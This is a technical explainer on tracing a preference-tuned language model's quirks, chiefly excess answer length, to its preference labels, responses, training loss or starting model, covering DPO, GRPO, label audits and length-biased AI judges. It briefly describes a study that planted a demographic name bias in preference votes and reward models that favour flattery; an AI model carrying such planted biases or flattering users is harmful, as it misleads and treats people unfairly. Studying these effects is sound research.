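# Finding Out Whether a Preference-Tuned Language Model's Quirk Comes from Its Data or Its Training Loss

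## What preference tuning does and where a quirk can enter

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Raters, who may be people or other AI models, compare two answers to the same prompt, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to write more answers like the ones the raters preferred. The original form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Tuned models also pick up quirks, which are measurable habits that their developers did not intend. The best-studied quirk is writing longer answers than the content needs.

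Many models write longer answers than they need to. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) compared model answers with reference answers on several datasets. Models from the GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral families mostly wrote three to ten times the reference length, and Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 models often wrote more than ten times. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 models 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered in one word, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 added the planet's diameter and other facts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, also had the lowest excess length overall, so long answers don't simply come with greater capability.

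Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, tuned a model on two public sets of human preferences in which the preferred answers were only about 5% and 8% longer, on average, than the rejected ones. The tuned model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. The extra length could come from the raters or from the training loss. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points to the raters, because average users often like a longer, more complete answer and training fits the model to the average rater. This explains why the answers got longer, but whether it explains how much longer they got depends on what the loss does with a small preference.

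### From comparisons to a reward

Preference tuning normally starts from a model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to predict good answers to prompts one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one). The model gives each token a probability that depends on everything before it. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. Researchers call the model in this role a policy.

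The data for the next stage are preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt and two responses, one that the rater chose, $y_w$, and one that the rater rejected, $y_l$. To turn such choices into numbers, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

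$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 1, the response with that reward has a 73% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these chances, because they depend only on the difference.

In classical RLHF, developers fit a reward model to the pairs. This is a separate network, often a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. They then tune the language model towards high reward while holding it near the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write this goal as

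$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It grows as the policy moves away from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly moving away is penalized.

This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives step by step. Dividing the goal by $-\beta$ turns it into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. The reward can go inside the logarithm, which gives $\log\big(\pi / (\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta})\big)$. Let $Z(x)$ be the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$ over all possible responses. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the denominator a proper probability distribution, and the quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence between the policy and that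 distribution, minus a constant. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are equal, so

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The exponential matters for diagnosis because it magnifies small preferences. If raters shown two otherwise identical answers pick the one with bullet points 55 times in 100, the Bradley-Terry reward difference is $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of bullet points by $e^{2.0}$, about 7.4. Correct optimization would therefore raise a model's use of bullet points from 50% to 88%.

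In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) showed how strongly a bias planted in preference data can affect a model. They took response pairs from a public dataset and ended each response with a signature whose first name signalled a gender and a race. Sixty simulated raters then voted with an average bias of about 1.0 in log-odds towards the favoured names, so between two equally good answers they would pick the one with the favoured name about seven times in ten. The model used both kinds of signature equally often before tuning and gave the favoured kind a probability of 0.96 afterwards.

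A tuned model can go well past its data in the direction the data lean. The doubling that Park and colleagues found therefore doesn't show by itself that the loss is responsible. They also found that a smaller $\beta$ gave longer answers, but we would expect that too if tuning magnified a lean in the data.

### DPO and GRPO

The tuning method in both of those experiments was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. It works with log-ratios. The log-ratio of a response under a policy $\pi$ is $\ell(y) = \log\big(\pi(y \mid x) \big/ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which is positive when the policy gives the response more probability than the reference model does. Rafailov and colleagues solved the optimum for the reward, which in terms of the optimal policy's log-ratio $\ell^*$ is

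$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\ell^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is practically impossible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference between two responses. What remains is a loss that needs only the log-ratios $\ell_\theta$ of the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,\ell_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

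Each of the two terms inside the sigmoid is an implicit reward, the score that the tuned model in effect gives a response. Their difference is the margin, and training widens it. Since the log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, so is the implicit reward, as *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) spells out. For a response with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$ it is

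$$\beta\,\ell_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big(\ell_\theta(y_1) + \ell_\theta(y_2) + \dots + \ell_\theta(y_T)\big),$$

where each token's log-ratio takes the prompt and the earlier tokens as given.

*From r to Q\** (2024) derives DPO at the level of single tokens. DPO scores an answer by summing the log-ratios of its tokens, which is the reason to suspect that the loss could cause a preference for length. If every token has a log-ratio of 0.01, a 20-token answer totals 0.2 (before the factor $\beta$) and a 200-token answer totals 2.0. When the log-ratios are negative, longer answers get lower totals, so the formula alone doesn't determine whether training will make answers longer or shorter. That depends on the gradient of the loss and on the preference pairs.

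DPO and training with a reward model lead to the same optimum in theory, but they differ in practice because DPO uses a fixed set of responses, often written by other models, and never samples new ones from the model during training.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does sample as it goes. For each prompt the current model writes a group of $G$ responses, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. GRPO turns each score $r_i$ into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

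$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, and the update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. A KL term again keeps the model close to a reference model. The original objective also divides each response's contribution by its length, which may itself cause length effects. Clipping stops the update from pushing a token further once its probability has changed by more than a set fraction since the responses were sampled.

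### Six places to look

*DeepSeekMath* splits any such training method into a data source, a reward function and an algorithm. Tracing a quirk requires a finer split, because the quirk can come from the labels, the responses in the pairs, the loss, implementation details, the starting model or the evaluation.

The obvious place for a quirk to enter is the labels. Ferrara and colleagues' signatures show that biased votes are enough to produce a strong habit. AI raters are also biased. Lambert notes that GPT-4, a common judge in public datasets, is known to rate long answers and text like its own more highly.

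The responses can introduce a quirk even when every label is a fair judgement of quality. Lambert describes two open model releases, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose developers took the chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family. Any difference in style between the two models correlates with the label, so the tuned model can learn it even though no rater expressed a view on style.

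The loss is a possible source of a quirk because, as described above, it sums over tokens, sets $\beta$, and can change the probability of text that appears in neither response. Implementation details such as clipping are also possible sources, and are easier to overlook. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that clipping gives tokens that were already likely more room to gain, whatever the reward favours. With a limit of 20%, a token at probability 0.50 can rise to 0.60 before the clip takes effect, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. How much this matters is disputed, and Chen and colleagues argue that the bias is too small to act as a learning signal.

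The optimal policy contains the starting (reference) model as the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the reward is the same for all responses, the optimal policy is the reference model, including any quirks it already had. A long answer from a tuned model is therefore no evidence about tuning until someone has measured the reference model on the same prompts. Lambert thinks the choice among DPO-like algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data, which is a reason to check those two first.

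Evaluation can falsely suggest a quirk or hide a real one. It can also introduce a quirk into the released model, because developers use scores to choose which version to release. A judge that favours length will tend to pick the wordiest candidate. Lambert reports that the Olmo 3 team preferred a version with better mathematics, coding and reasoning scores to the versions that did best on chat benchmarks with AI judges.

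A single effect can have possible causes in several of these places. When researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives three competing explanations. Clipping may have amplified a style of reasoning the model already had. The model may have seen the test problems before, since it could reconstruct more than half of the benchmark from the first 60% of each problem. Or the gain may depend on how strong the starting model is. The studies behind these explanations used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and the question is still open.

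### Sorting causes by intervention

Inspecting the preference data won't settle such questions. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes cannot distinguish a feature that makes answers better from a bias that all raters share, because both produce the same probability for every judgement. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that many reward functions fit the comparisons used to train a reward model, and that more data of the same kind doesn't narrow them down.

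A better way to find a quirk's cause is to change one part of training and hold the rest fixed. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO, with and without a penalty on length. With the penalty, the model gave shorter answers but became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without it, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

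A quirk is data-driven if it changes when the labels or responses change and the loss stays the same. It is objective-driven if it appears even though the labels do not favour it and also changes when the loss changes. The second definition needs both conditions because changing the loss can also reduce a quirk that came from the data. Ferrara and colleagues planted the name bias in the votes, yet a modified DPO loss with a bias term for the raters removed 81 to 95% of the resulting shift.

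"Data-driven" also doesn't mean that the raters were wrong. They may have had good reasons to prefer longer answers.

An interaction is the part of an effect that appears only when a given kind of data meets a given loss. Take a starting model that averages 100 words per answer, and four training runs with these invented results:

| Average answer length in words | Loss A | Loss B |
|---|---|---|
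| Neutral labels | 100 | 120 |
| Labels that favour length | 130 | 200 |

Under loss A, the labels add 30 words. With neutral labels, switching to loss B adds 20. If the two effects added up, the last run would give 150 words. It gives 200, and the extra 50 are the interaction. Because of this interaction, there is no single answer to what share of the 100 added words comes from the data. The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. If the last run had given 156 words, the effects would multiply exactly (1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56), so there would be no interaction on a ratio scale but still one of 6 words on an additive scale.

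### Three meanings of balanced data

The table assumes that someone can supply neutral labels. Researchers usually say "balanced data" for this, and the phrase covers three different things.

If both answers in each pair have the same value for a feature, such as a length of exactly 80 tokens, no label can express a preference for that feature. In Ferrara and colleagues' model, the rater's bias term drops out of such pairs, so only pairs that differ on the feature reveal the bias.

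It can also mean equal counts, where the longer answer wins in half the pairs and the shorter answer wins in the other half. This version is the easiest to arrange and the weakest.

The strictest meaning is that the labels are statistically independent of the feature. If the two answers in each pair are numbered 1 and 2 at random, independence requires that answer 1 wins with probability one half, whatever the size or sign of the length gap between them. Longer and shorter answers then win equally often, apart from sampling noise.

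A dataset can teach a model to prefer longer answers even when the longer answer wins in only half the pairs. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs. In 50 of them, the prompt asks for an explanation and the chosen answer is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one. In the other 50, the prompt asks for a fact and the chosen answer is 10 tokens shorter. The size of the gap predicts every label, and the chosen answers are on average 95 tokens longer than the rejected ones. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these pairs with length as its only input learns a reward of about 0.018 per token, which favours an answer 100 tokens longer by odds of about six to one. An experimenter who checked only the win counts, then saw a DPO model grow wordy on this dataset, would wrongly attribute the wordiness to the loss instead of the data.

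Labels can be associated with length only because length is associated with quality. If the longer answers in a dataset are more often correct and the raters reward correctness, the labels will favour length even though the raters don't care about it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) deals with this when testing reward models by rewriting answers to school mathematics problems at different lengths while keeping them correct. The goal is for the reward not to change with length when correctness is fixed, which is different from having no association with length overall. Assigning each label by coin flip makes the labels independent of length in both senses, but it also removes all their information about quality.

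## Measure the quirk and write down what each cause predicts

The first step is to measure the quirk in four sets of answers: the chosen responses, the rejected responses, the starting model's outputs and the tuned model's outputs. Both models should answer the same held-out prompts with the same sampling settings and length limit. The difference between the chosen and rejected responses shows how strongly the data favors the quirk, and the difference between the two models' outputs shows how much the quirk changed during tuning.

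The starting model needs to be measured too, because comparing the tuned model only with its training data can exaggerate the effect of tuning. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tuned a small Llama model that already wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. In one DPO run, both answers in every training pair had three headings, and the tuned model wrote 6.1. That is about twice as many as in the data, but only 0.2 more than before tuning.

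Repeating the training run with different random seeds also matters, because sampling more answers from one tuned model gives a better estimate of that model's average but doesn't show how much the average varies between runs. Lamparth and colleagues used four seeds for each setting of their length-penalty experiment. Several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) are also worth measuring, because a quirk can appear early and then grow or fade.

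Lamparth and colleagues also explain why measurements on the preference data can't replace measurements on the tuned model's own answers. They define a reward's reliance on a feature as the feature's coefficient in the best linear fit to the reward. That coefficient depends on which answers are included in the fit, so a reward can show no reliance on length across a preference dataset but rely on it strongly across the tuned model's answers. They recommend tracking other features at the same time, such as confidence and flattery, because suppressing one habit can strengthen another.

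### The doubling in Park and colleagues' experiment

The study that opened the question for DPO used two public datasets. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless set (HH) contains conversations with an assistant, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts. Park and colleagues give these lengths in tokens:

| Dataset | Responses | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Chosen | 79.6 | 57 | 74.0 |
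| HH | Rejected | 75.7 | 51 | 73.3 |
| TL;DR | Chosen | 37.9 | 36 | 13.9 |
| TL;DR | Rejected | 35.2 | 34 | 13.4 |

Which dataset favors longer answers more depends on the statistic. Comparing means, the chosen answers are 5% longer than the rejected ones on HH and 8% longer on TL;DR. Comparing medians, they are 12% longer on HH and 6% longer on TL;DR. In standard deviations of length, the gap is about 0.05 on HH and 0.2 on TL;DR.

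Park and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open model, and then trained it with DPO at $\beta$ = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. They sampled 256 answers of up to 512 tokens from each model. With a standard deviation of 74 tokens, the average length of 256 answers has a standard error of about 4.6 tokens, so sampling error can't explain the doubling in length they found, an increase of 80 tokens. But 256 answers are too few to detect a gap as small as the one in the HH data.

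The growth was also fast. On HH with $\beta = 0.1$, the model's answers almost doubled in length within the first 10% of an epoch (one pass through the data). Its win rate, the share of comparisons in which a GPT-4 judge preferred its answer to the dataset's chosen one, peaked at the same point. Length kept rising through two epochs, but the win rate did not improve. A developer who measured only the final model would miss that most of the lengthening came at the start.

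Other training runs have peaked early too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR with DPO and two related losses. Runs that could move far from the reference model did best after about a quarter of the data and then got worse.

### How a lean of a few tokens could double the length

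A rough calculation shows that the data alone could produce growth of this size. Suppose raters give a small extra reward $c$ for each token, and length is otherwise unrelated to quality. Suppose also that the two responses in each pair are independent samples from the starting model, whose answer lengths have variance $s^2$. If the first response is $d$ tokens longer, it wins with probability about $\tfrac{1}{2} + cd/4$ under the Bradley-Terry model. On average over pairs, the chosen responses are then about $cs^2$ tokens longer than the rejected ones.

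The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{c|y|/\beta}$, where $|y|$ is its length. For small $c/\beta$, this raises the mean length by about $cs^2/\beta$, so

$$\text{growth in mean length} \approx \frac{\text{chosen length} - \text{rejected length}}{\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the gap of 3.9 tokens on HH becomes 39 extra tokens, an increase of about 50% in answer length. The gap of 2.7 on TL;DR becomes 27, or about 74%. Halving $\beta$ doubles both increases. HH has a long tail of very long answers, which the exponential weights most heavily, so the true optimum there would be longer than this approximation gives. A correct loss with slightly biased labels might therefore roughly double answer length.

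The same formula fails badly on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 graded answers from various models. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chosen responses average 269 tokens and the rejected ones 235. With $\beta = 0.1$, that gap of 34 tokens would imply about 340 extra tokens. But when Park and colleagues ran DPO on this dataset with Phi-2, Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter model, average length rose only from 252 to 276.

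Several things could explain this. One epoch of training may stop well short of the optimum. The longer UltraFeedback answers may have been preferred because they contained more useful material, which would make the reward for length itself smaller than the gap suggests. The starting model and the test prompts also differed. The same loss with the same $\beta$ gave about 100% growth in one setting and 9% in another, even though the second had the larger lean, so neither the lean nor the loss alone predicts the amount of growth.

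Geng and colleagues provide a cleaner demonstration that preference tuning can go far beyond its data. They trained their Llama model to prefer answers with three bold headings over answers with two:

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |
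| DPO, three in both answers | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the model's number of headings towards the number in its examples. The preferred answers had more headings than the rejected ones, and DPO kept increasing the number until the model was turning nearly every word into a heading. Swapping the preference labels reversed the effect, and it disappeared when the preferred and rejected answers no longer differed in headings, so that difference in the data caused the growth.

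This doesn't answer the question for length. The DPO loss has no term that counts headings, but it does sum over tokens, so it could be neutral towards headings and still favour longer answers. Also, every pair in the heading experiment had the same preference about headings, while Park and colleagues' datasets favour longer answers only slightly on average.

### Why the loss remains a suspect

Published explanations of DPO's wordiness disagree about the cause. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, attributes it to the loss, which sums over tokens. When two responses differ in length, the reward gap between them therefore partly reflects length, so the model's developers average over tokens instead. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes the wordiness to the data, because the gradient encourages verbosity if the chosen responses are systematically longer.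 In HH and TL;DR, paired responses differ in length and the chosen ones are systematically longer, so the lengths that Park and colleagues measured fit either explanation.

Rafailov and colleagues describe another way the loss could matter. DPO compares only the responses in the dataset and barely constrains how much probability goes to everything else. Their simplest example has one prompt, three possible responses, and two contradictory labels: the first response beats the second, and the second beats the first. Suppose the reference model gives these two equal probability. A policy that gives each of them 50% then has the same loss as one that gives each 1% and puts 98% on the third response, which no rater ever saw. This could explain why a tuned model writes answers of a length that is rare in its data. It doesn't explain why they are longer, since the loss would equally allow probability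 to shift to very short answers. Something else has to favor longer answers, such as a bias in the labels, the sum over tokens, or a tendency of the starting model.

The longer answers at smaller $\beta$ and the rapid early growth are consistent with both explanations. A smaller $\beta$ would magnify a bias in the data as well as a flaw in the loss, and a model could quickly learn a feature as simple as length from either source.

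### What the implicit reward shows

To look for the source, Park and colleagues fitted a straight line to implicit reward against length and computed $R^2$, the share of the variation in reward that length explains. On the chosen and rejected responses in the dataset, the relationship was weak or absent. On the tuned models' own answers, length explained 30 to 46% of the variation. They concluded that the implicit reward behaves reasonably on answers like those in its training data but increases with length when it extrapolates to answers unlike them.

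Some of this correlation would appear even in a model with no preference for length. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and its average over the model's own samples is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. For example, tuning might change a model's choice of words but not its chance of stopping at any point, so its answers stay the same length. If each sampled token adds 0.02 to the log-ratio on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of the others, and answer lengths average 150 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, then differences in length contribute $100^2 \times 0.02^2 = 4$ to the variance of the log-ratio. Chance variation between tokens contributes $150 \times 0.2^2 = 6$, so length explains 40% of the variance even though tuning did not make the answers longer.

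Park and colleagues' results support this caution. The 30 to 46% range includes models they trained with a length penalty, whose answers were much closer in length to the starting model's.

Accumulation is probably not the whole explanation. In the imagined model, $R^2$ rises as the policy moves further from the reference. But when Rafailov and colleagues ran the same regression on several model sizes, length explained more of the variance when the policy had less room to move, and more in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features. As a control, repeating the regression on a model tuned with length-neutral labels would show how much correlation to expect when the data contain no length preference.

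### Longer answers and biased judges

Token counts don't depend on a judge's opinion, so a biased judge can't create the doubling in length. Judges matter when asking whether the added length makes the answers better. They matter even more for quirks such as flattery, where a judge may have to measure the quirk itself.

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that answer length strongly affects the results. Prompting the baseline model to be concise gave it a win rate of 22.9% against its normal answers, while prompting it to give as much detail as possible gave it 64.3%.

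Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{model} + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{length difference}}{\text{its standard deviation}}\right) + \text{instruction}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers the tested model, $\phi$ measures the effect of length, and the last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the concise and detailed versions scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The corrected scores also ranked models more similarly to human voters on the Chatbot Arena website, with a rank correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94.

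Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, object to correcting for length after the judge has voted. In their test, people preferred GPT-4's concise answers to its normal ones 10.8% of the time. The LLM judge's raw win rate for the concise answers was 16.0%, and the length-controlled rate was 35.2%. The comparison is a little unfair to the correction, because people voted on the answers at their actual lengths, while the correction estimates the vote if the lengths were equal. Still, a shorter answer often leaves out content, and a regression on length may remove the penalty for missing content along with the penalty for being short.

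Hu and colleagues' alternative, AdapAlpaca, has GPT-4 write reference answers in five length bands, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000. The judge then compares each answer with a reference from the same band. They applied it to Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO:

| Model size | Growth in answer length | Win-rate gain, AlpacaEval | Win-rate gain, AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 39% | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
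| 13B | 44% | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70B | 45% | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Most of the gain remains after matching, so longer answers don't fully explain DPO's improvement in the judge's assessment. But the matching is coarse. The 7B model's average answer grew from 204 words to 283, and both lengths fall within a single band, so the last column may still include some advantage from length.

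Raw and controlled win rates can also rise together. When Huang and colleagues ran DPO on a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with the UltraFeedback pairs, the raw rate rose by 13.1 points and the controlled rate by 13.7, so length bias in the judge contributed little to the improvement. Neither figure measures whether the answers became longer, so a diagnosis of wordiness also needs token counts.

### Predictions for the tests

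Huang and colleagues also describe a dataset that could separate the explanations better than HH or TL;DR. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote all the responses, and a reward model ranked them. The chosen responses average 357 tokens and the rejected ones 366, so the average gap could not explain why a model tuned on these pairs grew wordier. A researcher would still need to check for the kind of hidden bias described earlier, in which the size of the length gap predicts the label.

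It helps to write predictions down before running any test, because someone who already has the results can usually find a tendency in the data, or a property of the loss, that fits them. It also helps to decide in advance what will count as growth, such as a change larger than the spread between seeds.

The table uses wordiness as the example quirk and treats each cause as if it acted alone. "Neutral" means the labels are independent of length. The last two rows cover training with a reward model or another explicit reward, and their loss column includes the reinforcement-learning algorithm.

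| Test | Data | Loss | Interaction | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the labels and the reward model | Labels or rewards favour longer answers | No lean is necessary | The pairs have a lean or another relevant property, such as large length gaps | No lean is necessary |
| Make the labels neutral or reverse them, with the same loss | Growth stops with neutral labels and reverses with reversed ones | Growth continues with neutral labels | The labels have a larger effect under some losses than others | Length stays near its starting level |
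| Derive the gradient of the loss | It lengthens answers only if the pairs lean that way | It lengthens answers even on neutral pairs | Its effect depends on the particular pairs | It has no steady effect on length |
| Change the loss, with the same pairs | Growth continues under other losses that fit the labels, though its size may change | Growth stops under some losses, including on neutral pairs | The change of loss matters more for some pairs than others | Length stays near its starting level |
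| Track the probability of preferred answers | Probability moves towards long answers like the preferred ones | Preferred answers lose probability to longer text outside the pairs | This loss of probability occurs only with certain pairs | Average length barely changes |
| Select the starting model's highest-reward answers, without further training | Selection alone gives longer answers | Selection adds no length, but training does | Training adds more length than the reward and the algorithm would separately | Neither selection nor training adds length |
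| Train with a reward that does not favour length | Growth stops | Growth continues | Growth is smaller than the same algorithm gives with a length-favouring reward, or absent | Length stays near its starting level |

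## Audit the labels and the reward model

An audit looks for the quirk in the preference data before training. It requires far fewer resources than a training run and can show whether, and how strongly, the labels favour a habit. The main checks are to measure how much a feature differs between chosen and rejected responses, count how often the response with the feature wins, regress the labels on the feature, and run a test on answers rewritten to differ only in that feature.

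### Measuring the lean in the labels

For length, the gap is the chosen response's token count minus the rejected response's. The distribution of gaps matters as well as the average, because the size of a gap can predict the label.

For a feature that a response either has or lacks, an auditor takes the pairs in which only one response has it and counts how often that response won. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) did this for a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which many open reward models train on. The response with list formatting won 65.5% of the time, and the response with jargon won 54.4% of the time.

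A high win rate may still explain few of the labels. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measure how often someone who saw only the feature $f$ would guess the label correctly:

$$\text{Acc}_f = P\big(f(y_w) > f(y_l)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(f(y_w) = f(y_l)\big).$$

A value of one half means the feature carries no information about the label. If lists win 65.5% of the pairs that differ, but only a fifth of pairs differ, the accuracy is 53.1%. The win rate measures how strongly raters favour the feature, while the accuracy shows how much of the dataset that preference affects.

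Neither number distinguishes a preference for the feature from a preference for something correlated with it. Suppose raters compare 400 pairs of answers. In 200 pairs, only one answer is correct, and raters always choose it. The correct answer is also the longer one in 140 of these pairs. In the other 200 pairs, both answers are correct, and raters choose the longer one 100 times. Longer answers win 60% of all pairs, but only half of the pairs in which the answers are equally good.

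A regression makes the same comparison when quality is a matter of degree:

$$\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1)} = a \cdot (\text{quality gap}) + b \cdot (\text{length gap}).$$

Here $b$ estimates how much raters favour length at equal quality. If the quality score is noisy, part of the effect of quality ends up in $b$, because length then carries information about quality that the score misses. If the score comes from an AI judge that overrates long answers, the quality term absorbs some of the raters' preference for length and $b$ comes out too small. Even if the true $b$ is zero, tuning can still change the length of a model's answers, since the model may learn length as a stand-in for quality.

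### Rewriting answers to isolate one feature

Counterfactual pairs don't require a quality score. An experimenter takes one answer, changes a single feature, and checks which version a rater or reward model prefers.

Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to have more of the feature, then rewrote that version to take the feature out again. The experimenters compared the two rewritten versions because rewriting leaves other traces, such as smoother phrasing, and a comparison with the original answer would mix those traces with the feature. Three people judged each pair.

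The study tested four reward models trained on Skywork data and three general models acting as judges. They preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. Averaged over the five features, their choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. But people preferred structured answers about as often as the reward models did, so a strong preference isn't a fault in itself.

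On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models turn slight patterns in their training data into much stronger preferences. This is similar to how the exponential in the optimal policy amplifies small rewards, but it would be an additional step before any policy training.

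The evidence for this is indirect. The reward models could have inherited some of these preferences from the language models they were trained from. The rewrites also changed more than one thing. In the sample pair for length, the longer answer about exercise recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so it also has more information and technical vocabulary.

The preference rates also don't measure the size of the reward difference. A reward model that gave every list an extra 0.01 would score the list higher in every otherwise equal pair, but with $\beta = 0.1$, this would raise the optimal policy's odds of writing a list by only about 11%. An extra reward of 0.5 would give the same preference rate but multiply the odds by about 150. An audit of a reward model should therefore report the average reward difference as well as the preference rate.

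To fix the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and fine-tuned the reward models on the results. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness but only 3.4 for length. It rose for structure, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%. On those two features the reward models had favored the rewritten answers no more than people did, so training against the feature overcorrected them. The experiment shows that data can change a reward model's preferences, but it doesn't show that the original data created them.

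### Reward models and judges that disagree about length

Reward models don't all favour long answers. *One Bias After Another* tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer averaging 171 words, a wrong one averaging 184, and a verbose correct one averaging 477.

An older reward model, built on the DeBERTa language model, performed at chance on answers of normal length but usually picked the correct answer when that answer was verbose. Several newer models were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

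AI judges differ too. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five of them 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so that an unbiased judge would call a tie. Another set of pairs had the same content as plain prose and in Markdown, the markup for bold text, headings and lists. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer (or Markdown) answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other:

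| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

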